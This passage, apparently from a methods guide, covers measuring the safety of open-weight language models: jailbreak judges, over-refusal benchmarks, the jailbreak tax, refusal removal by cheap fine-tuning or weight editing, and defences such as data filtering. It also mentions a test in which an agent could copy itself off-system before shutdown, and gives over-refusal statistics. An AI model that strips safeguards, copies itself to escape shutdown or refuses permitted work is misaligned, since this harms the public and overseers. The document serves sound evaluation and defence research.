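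The real miss rate may be higher than the rate in the sample. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues chose about as many answers that the judge had flagged as answers it had passed. If the judge flags far fewer than half of the answers in the full test, passed answers, including any missed jailbreaks, make up a larger share of the full test than of the sample. The tester can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the full test.

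*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. The researchers compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models, and found the judges only slightly more accurate than chance. On plain requests without a jailbreak, HarmBench's judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged, and people considered only 22% of these harmful. Selecting answers this way excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so the results are better evidence about difficult cases than about judges' accuracy on a whole test.

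Some judging errors come from a model's style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The length of an answer may also affect how accurately it is judged. In HarmBench's tests, measured success rates fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect judge error, since adding text to a harmful answer should not normally make it harmless. Ameur and colleagues cite a similar pattern for three judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% among the longest third. Longer runs may differ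 in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Asking the same judge several times reduces random variation but not consistent mistakes. The majority of nine independent verdicts is right 73% of the time if the judge has a 60% chance of being right about an answer, but only 27% of the time if it has a 40% chance. Using several different judges doesn't reliably fix this either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed and were usually wrong.

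### How many human labels a comparison needs

The number depends on the quality of the judge. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. The part that comes from estimating the judge's errors is

[a² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people have labelled. The table applies it to two models with true rates of 50%, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels. It leaves out the sampling error from testing a limited number of requests.

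| Judge | Labels per model | 95% margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The judge of Models G and H | 200 | ±13 points |
| The judge of Models G and H | 1,300 | ±5 points |
| A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% | 200 | ±5 points |

A few hundred labels per model are enough for a good judge, but a mediocre one may need more than a thousand. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels in total narrow the interval for one model to less than 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it.

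A tester with a weak judge may do better with human labels alone. If people label 200 randomly chosen answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference between them is about ±10 points, including sampling error. Lee and colleagues' results imply that if a judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, the correction can beat human labels alone only when the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. Even at 95% accuracy, the correction helps only when the true rate of harmful answers is between about 6% and 94%, and many robust models fall below that range.

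For those models, labeling the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest is more efficient. Suppose a judge flags 50 of a model's 1,000 answers, and people find 30 of them harmful. They also read a random 190 of the 950 unflagged answers and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests about 10 among all 950. The estimated true rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, though the 10 is a rough figure because it is based on only two answers. This method doesn't assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model. Ameur and colleagues recommend a more general version, a random human audit of each system, which kept the bias below 0.3 points in their simulation.

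Human labellers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. Timm and colleagues' reviewers reread, without seeing either verdict, the 84 answers on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed, and sided with the judge on 18. They did not recheck the answers on which both agreed, so any shared mistakes remain.

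Partial compliance is especially hard to label. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 answers, deliberately weighted towards cases where automated judges disagreed. The two human raters classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 103 times and the safety classifier Llama Guard 102 times. Labellers need a rule for partial answers before they start. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, while Timm and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it gives specific, usable guidance.

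### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A reasoning model can write harmful details while it thinks and then refuse in its final answer. Li, Zhen and colleagues count a response as safe only if both the reasoning and the answer are safe. Compared with scoring the answer alone, this rule can raise a model's attack success rate but not lower it, as long as the judge's verdict on the answer stays the same.

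Suppose a model gives a harmful final answer to 10 of 100 requests and refuses the other 90, but its reasoning contains harmful details in 15 of those refusals. Its attack success rate is 10% if the tester scores only the final answers and 25% if she also scores the reasoning. A model that gives the same final answers without writing out its reasoning would score 10% under either rule.

The stricter rule suits claims about what an attacker can get from an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning. Scoring only the answer makes more sense for a product that hides the reasoning from users. Since a comparison may include both kinds of system, testers should publish both rates.

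Judging both the reasoning and the answer also gives the judge two chances to make a false positive. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of responses in which both parts are harmless. Reasoning may be especially easy to misjudge, since a model may describe a dangerous request while deciding whether to refuse it, so the tester should have people label samples of the reasoning and the answers separately.

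## Separating safety from over-refusal and from incapacity

A low attack success rate can be misleading even if every test request is harmful and the judge makes no mistakes. The model may refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, or it may be too weak to write a harmful answer that works.

### Why refusing everything gets a perfect score

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message would have an attack success rate of 0 ÷ 200, or 0%, on a test of 200 harmful requests, which is the best possible score. The program would also be useless, but a test made up only of harmful requests can't detect that.

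Adding harmless prompts to a safety test reveals over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page gives results for 26 older models on 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. A model's score is the fraction of prompts it handles correctly, by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.92, while Llama 2 70B tied for last place with exactly 0.5. A model that refuses everything would score 0.5, and so would one that answers everything, so testers should publish the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately.

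### Tests that include harmless requests

The harmless requests need to resemble the harmful ones, because almost any model will answer an obviously harmless question. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The paper concludes that models refused the harmless prompts because they were overly sensitive to certain words. The test is now too easy for most models, and Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated.

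Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A lightly safeguarded model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one into five harmless versions. Three other models then voted on whether each version really was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89), so most of the models that looked safe were also refusing too much.

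Many testers use OR-Bench's hard subset, about 1,000 harmless prompts that Cui and colleagues chose because at least three leading models of the time had refused them. Refusal rates on it are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of these prompts before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and that the model itself refused another 6.2%.

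The same study found that searching answers for stock refusal phrases, an inexpensive method that Cui and colleagues used on their full set, can give badly wrong refusal rates. On a wider pool of prompts, the phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from a judge model, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge model gave 11.5%.

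*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, with a harmless prompt by the same writer. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request to retell a 1950 robbery in Boston with modern technology, including how the robbers disable the security systems. The harmless version is a request for only an account of the robbery.

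For each harmful prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific ingredients for an explosive. The risk score is the average percentage of these questions that at least two of three judge models answer yes to. DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 78 and refused 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 405B had a risk score of 23 but refused 5%. The closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, and refused 21.8%.

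### Current results for open-weight models

Newer open-weight models do much better than DeepSeek R1 on harmful prompts. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a risk score of 18.7 and Qwen 3.8 Max 21.3, compared with 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Scale lists over-refusal scores only for older models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from refusing more prompts of all kinds. The scoring also favours closed models with filters, because it counts a blocked harmful prompt as safe but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal.

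The *Beam Model Technical Report* has more detailed results for 13 open-weight models, including Beam, which the company Reflection released in November 2026. Reflection tested them on human-written conversations about 15 kinds of harm and on 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of requests that some of the models refused or steered elsewhere. The first column is an average over the 15 kinds of harm.

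| Model | Harmful requests | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.1% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 80.6% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 2.3% |

None of these models refuses much in ordinary use. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects are a harder test. Beam complied with only 81.5% of them, and with 70.8% of requests in a grey area that Reflection still considered permissible. A nurse asking about overdoses would meet far more refusals than the second column suggests. Reflection also used this test to check Beam during training, which may have helped Beam rank first.

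Reflection also counts an incoherent reply as a failure on both harmful and harmless requests, so a model can't be rated safe for producing nonsense.

In biology, open-weight models mostly err by answering dangerous prompts rather than by refusing harmless ones. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 398 prompts that they should refuse and 144 that they should answer. The open-weight models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek V3.1) and 47.1% (gpt-oss-120b) of the dangerous prompts, and nearly all of these models answered at least 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were on subjects close to dangerous ones.

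Much of that gap may reflect how willing each model is to refuse rather than how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured that second ability with d′, which is about 2.5 for Sonnet 4.6. If gpt-oss-120b refused 1% of the harmless prompts, its d′ would be about 2.3, nearly as good.

A model can refuse dangerous prompts more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. However, Google appears to have done this with a filter, which anyone running an open-weight model could leave out.

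A model can also refuse many requests without refusing the more dangerous ones more often. On the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones.

### Willingness and usefulness

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help an attacker, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine what it will share. Most refusal tests measure only what a model will share. Marshall and colleagues, for example, count an answer as compliance if it supplies the substance of what the user asked for, whether or not it is correct. FORTRESS goes further by checking for specific harmful details, but a low risk score can still come from either a refusal or a vague answer.

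Incapacity can make a model look good on other safety tests too. In one of Reflection's scenarios, an agent can copy itself to an outside computer before a shutdown interrupts its work. Several models got a perfect score without considering copying themselves, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would come before they finished.

Prompt injection results have the same weakness, as gpt-oss-120b's failed attacks in DTap suggested. In one of Reflection's injection tests, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 10.0% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash. But without an attack, Nemotron completed 21.7% of its tasks and DeepSeek completed 83.3%. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its completion rate gives 21% for Nemotron and 12% for DeepSeek, which reverses their order.

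This ratio is only a rough guide, since the attacker's task may be easier than the user's. The order stayed the same in Reflection's other injection test, where attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against Nemotron and 17.9% against DeepSeek. Nemotron completed 60.8% of its ordinary tasks in that test, so incapacity can't explain the whole difference.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can succeed and still give the attacker a bad answer, because the attack itself may confuse the model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse these questions, either with a system prompt or with extra training, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The tax is

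jailbreak tax = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U₀ is the original model's accuracy and U is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Leaving out the refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. With the rewriting attack PAIR, the tax reached 91%, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8%. Other attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of compliance, barely reduced accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

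Nikolić and colleagues also found the jailbreak tax with refusals they had not created themselves. They reworded maths problems to involve crimes, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training, and jailbreaks then reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. They measured this loss against the model's accuracy on the same problems reworded to involve harmless things like unicorns, so the unusual wording alone doesn't explain it.

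They found no sign that the tax is smaller for larger models, but a study from Anthropic did. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost an average of 7.7%.

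Most of the jailbreaks put the request into a code, and Haiku often failed to decode it. Jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least. The strongest attack, which an automated search had tuned to get past Anthropic's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable.

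The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. The attacks that reduced performance most in the earlier study repeatedly changed the text around the question, which could distract the model, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes that preserved the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak. A real attacker couldn't choose so well without an answer key, so their study may have underestimated the tax somewhat. Multiple-choice questions are also much easier than a long project. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

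Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the size of the tax for an open-weight model of similar ability is uncertain. The tax probably offers less protection for open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain the model instead. When Nikolić and colleagues retrained the Llama models to remove the refusals, the models kept most of their accuracy.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

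Both low and high capability can make a model look safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a developer can train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

Researchers scored the capability of 26 chat models using the single factor that explained the most variation (about 71%) in their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

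| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The criticism therefore doesn't apply to jailbreak tests, on which more capable models did slightly worse. The weaker models may have done better because they couldn't follow some of the attacks or write a harmful enough answer. When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a higher score is poor evidence of better safety training. The benchmark can still be useful, since a safety property may really improve as models become more capable.

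Nobody seems to have fully repeated this analysis on newer models, but later results bear on it. Petrova and Burden found a link between safety scores and general capability, which fits the argument well. Results from refusal tests are more mixed. Knight and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably safer, and that recent Gemini models had some of the highest risk scores. In the BioTIER results, GPT-5 refused 73.4% of dangerous prompts and GPT-5 mini 46.9%, so the more capable model looked safer. But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer than 30%, despite being far more capable than its predecessors. Capability may matter within a model family partly because developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, which is how Marshall and colleagues explain Claude Haiku 4.5's low refusal rate.

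### Reporting three results side by side

A tester can separate safety from over-refusal and incapacity by publishing three results for each model: how often it complies with harmful requests, how often it complies with harmless requests on the same subjects, and how good its answers are. In a hypothetical test of two models on fraud, specialists judge which harmful answers a criminal could actually use, and the tester also asks each model harmless finance questions with known answers.

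| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 40% | 20% |
| Share of those answers that are usable | 10% | 75% |
| Harmful requests that produce usable help | 4% | 15% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98% | 90% |
| Finance questions answered correctly | 15% | 80% |

Model J complies twice as often, so it loses on an ordinary refusal test. Once she counts the quality of the answers, the models trade places: a criminal gets usable help on 40% × 10% = 4% of requests from J and 20% × 75% = 15% from K. (Artificial Analysis and others combine refusals and helpfulness into one number, but doing so would hide the reason for the reversal.)

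Which model is safer depends on whether the claim is about the help a model gives today or about its safety training. J gives a criminal less usable help today, but only because it is bad at finance. If its developer made the next version as capable as K without changing how often it refuses, its rate of usable help would rise to 40% × 75% = 30%. To find out which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, the tester should compare each model with others that score similarly on the harmless finance questions, rather than with others of the same size. If another model also gets about 15% of those questions right but complies with only 10% of the harmful requests, J's low rate of usable help is not evidence of good safety training.

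## Testing whether safeguards survive retraining

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights. Tests that use only prompts leave the weights unchanged, so even a thorough search for jailbreaks covers only part of what an attacker can do.

Most such changes involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies do this to adapt a model to their own work. OpenAI calls it malicious fine-tuning when the aim is harm, and distinguishes between training a model to stop refusing harmful requests and training it to become better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. An attacker can also edit the weights without any training, which takes much less computation, or interfere with the model's internal activity while it runs.

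### What retraining removes

Retraining easily removes refusals. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI retrained an open-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and three closed models whose developers offered fine-tuning as a service (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Before retraining, all four refused almost every harmful request, and the highest StrongREJECT score was 0.06 out of 1. Afterwards, all four scored above 0.80.

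These scores can't be used to rank the models, because the amount of harmful training data ranged from 100 to 5,000 examples. A damaged model can also get a high score. One retrained version of the DeepSeek model scored over 0.93, but its answers had become much worse and it had stopped reasoning. The researchers found this only by reading the answers, and chose a lower-scoring version for their main result.

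An attacker needs little data or time. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the full paper from the same project, reports that as few as ten harmful examples could remove nearly all refusals. Retraining an open-weight model of about 8 billion parameters took an average of 15 minutes on data-centre chips.

Retraining a model to comply leaves most of its knowledge in place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards. They estimated

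effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model complies with. Accuracy is measured on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. In biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Altering the models barely changed their accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion).

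With their safeguards on, nearly all the Llama models had an effective dangerous capability below 0.05, whatever their size. The larger models' greater potential for harm became visible only after the researchers removed the safeguards. The formula may understate the difference between sizes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge.

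### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

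OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and taught it to search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

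The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests, and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.

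The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones such as managing time badly. None of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained models did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

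The main limitation is that Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This biases the comparison towards making gpt-oss look more dangerous. The bias is acceptable for deciding whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already download, because a small lead over unmodified rivals would probably shrink if the rivals had the same training. But the study can't show which model would be most dangerous after retraining.

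OpenAI's testing may also underestimate what gpt-oss could do. The training dataset was fairly small, the agents had only basic tools, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually cross a dangerous threshold. OpenAI was judging its own product. Its conclusion applies only to a model from 2025, so a newer one such as GLM-5.3 would need its own test.

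### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

One defence is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. If an attacker then removes the model's refusals, it responds to dangerous requests but lacks the information needed to help with them.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering the pretraining data creates safeguards that survive retraining. Their stronger filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the WMDP biology questions, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few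 hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier defences.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it. Gathering the data may well be harder than paying for the computing.

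Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that biologists use to study proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, cost only $47 to $79.

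Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when they could read the abstract of a relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. (Someone who can find the information may not need the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.)

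How well data filtering works depends on the subject and on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for behaviour such as refusing. They consider it an open question whether it can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is difficult when knowledge has both good and bad uses, but still calls it the safer option while post-training safeguards are so weak.

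Developers may be able to go further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining data as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which would deter some people but not a well-funded group.

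### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful uses. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen methods into two strategies. Some methods try to limit the effect of harmful training, for instance by simulating an attack during safety training and adjusting the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. Others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that it is useless to the attacker.

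The inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of steps of retraining, but outside testers have found that even the best last for only several hundred. The largest independent comparison is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, *TamperBench* searched the attack's settings over 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

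Every model had at least one serious weakness, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst-case scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.90, too close together to judge reliably which was safest. Smaller trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, produced similar scores.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences. The most effective, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability.

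Attackers may not even need to retrain a defended model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defenses, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. On one set of harmful requests, editing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the attack success rate from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM. The rates after editing count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With one version chosen in advance, they were 6% and 58%, so TAR seemed almost unaffected by an attacker with one attempt.

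### Why a single retraining budget misleads

Developers must choose a defence before release, and attackers can then train the model for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues therefore measured what happens as an attack continues. They applied six defences to each of four models and ran the same attack at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with StrongREJECT scores of 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

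One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the original. A longer attack might also still have succeeded.

More training doesn't always help the attacker. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost much of its general ability. An attacker would keep the most useful checkpoint, so a tester who measures only the final one could underestimate the danger.

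In another example, Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a tester who tried only the weak attack would have judged it a success. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82.

### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison gives the attacker the same opportunities against every model:

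- **Budget:** The tester uses the same range of budgets for each model, from no retraining up to the most that the attacker in the claim could afford. She reports both training steps and dollars, because each step costs more on a larger model.
- **Data:** Every model gets the same harmful examples. If one developer filtered out a subject, the tester also needs a run in which all the models train on text about that subject, since examples of compliance alone would not replace the missing knowledge.
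- **Search effort:** The tester tries the same number of training settings on each model and repeats the runs with different random seeds. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes as small as a new seed overturned conclusions about two defences.
- **Retained ability:** She measures general ability alongside harmful compliance at every budget. If a model has a special defence, she also attacks a version without it.

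An invented comparison of two models shows why she needs all of this.

| Retraining budget | Model L: harmful requests answered | Model L: ability score | Model M: harmful requests answered | Model M: ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 70 | 12% | 72 |
| $10 | 75% | 69 | 20% | 71 |
| $100 | 88% | 68 | 55% | 70 |
| $1,000 | 90% | 66 | 89% | 45 |

L looks safer on an ordinary refusal test, but an attacker with $10 gets far more help from L than from M. At $1,000, the models would appear equal on a test that ignored ability, although M has lost more than a third of its ability by then. If the tester allows a loss of ability of no more than 10%, as in TamperBench, the worst result is 90% for L and 55% for M.

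That limit compares each model with its own score before the attack, so it doesn't account for damage the defence had already done to the model, as happened with TAR. Publishing the actual ability scores makes such damage visible.

A closed model belongs in this comparison only if its developer lets customers retrain it. The tester should leave the developer's training-data checks on, because a real attacker would have to get past them.

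### Whether refusals are still worth comparing

Comparing refusal rates may seem pointless if anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars. *Illusory Safety* recommends that risk assessments assume refusals offer no protection and that the model will help with any request to the best of its ability.

This is largely right for determined attackers. The TamperBench results suggest that ordinary open-weight models of similar size are about equally likely to comply with harmful requests after retraining, so the differences that matter are in what they know and can do. A claim that such an attacker would get less help from one model needs evidence from retrained models rather than refusal rates for the released versions.

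But most people who use an open-weight model don't retrain it to cause harm. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot usually wants to keep the refusals, and its customers can't reach the weights. If one model helps with 2% of fraudulent requests and another with 20%, the choice affects how often the chatbot will help a fraudster. (A company that fine-tunes the model for its own purposes should test it again, because even harmless training can weaken refusals.)

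Refusals may also stop some casual misusers who run a model themselves but lack the skill or motive to retrain it. But these users can download a copy that someone else has already retrained, and running it takes about as much skill as running the original. Refusal rates therefore matter most when someone other than the user chooses which copy to run.

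## How composite red-teaming scores are built

A composite score combines several test results into one number by a stated rule. Leaderboards use composites because a buyer can't read a full test report on every model. The same results can put either of two models first, depending on the rule.

Cisco's public leaderboard has one of the simplest rules. Sambamoorthy and colleagues give single-turn and multi-turn results equal weight:

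combined score = 0.5 × single-turn resistance + 0.5 × multi-turn resistance

Resistance is the share of attacks that fail, or 100% minus the attack success rate.

### One pair of results under several rules

Suppose Model A resists 95% of single-turn attacks and 30% of multi-turn attacks, while Model B resists 75% and 55%. Model A also answers 90% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Model B answers 60%.

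| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two resistance rates | 62.5 | 65.0 | B |
| Average with 70% weight on single-turn | 75.5 | 69.0 | A |
| Root mean square | 70.4 | 65.8 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 45.6 | 63.5 | B |
| Closeness to a perfect result | 50.4 | 63.6 | B |
| Minimum | 30.0 | 55.0 | B |
| Average of three results, including harmless requests | 71.7 | 63.3 | A |

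The root mean square gives more weight to high results because it squares each result before averaging. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low results, and the minimum uses only the lowest.

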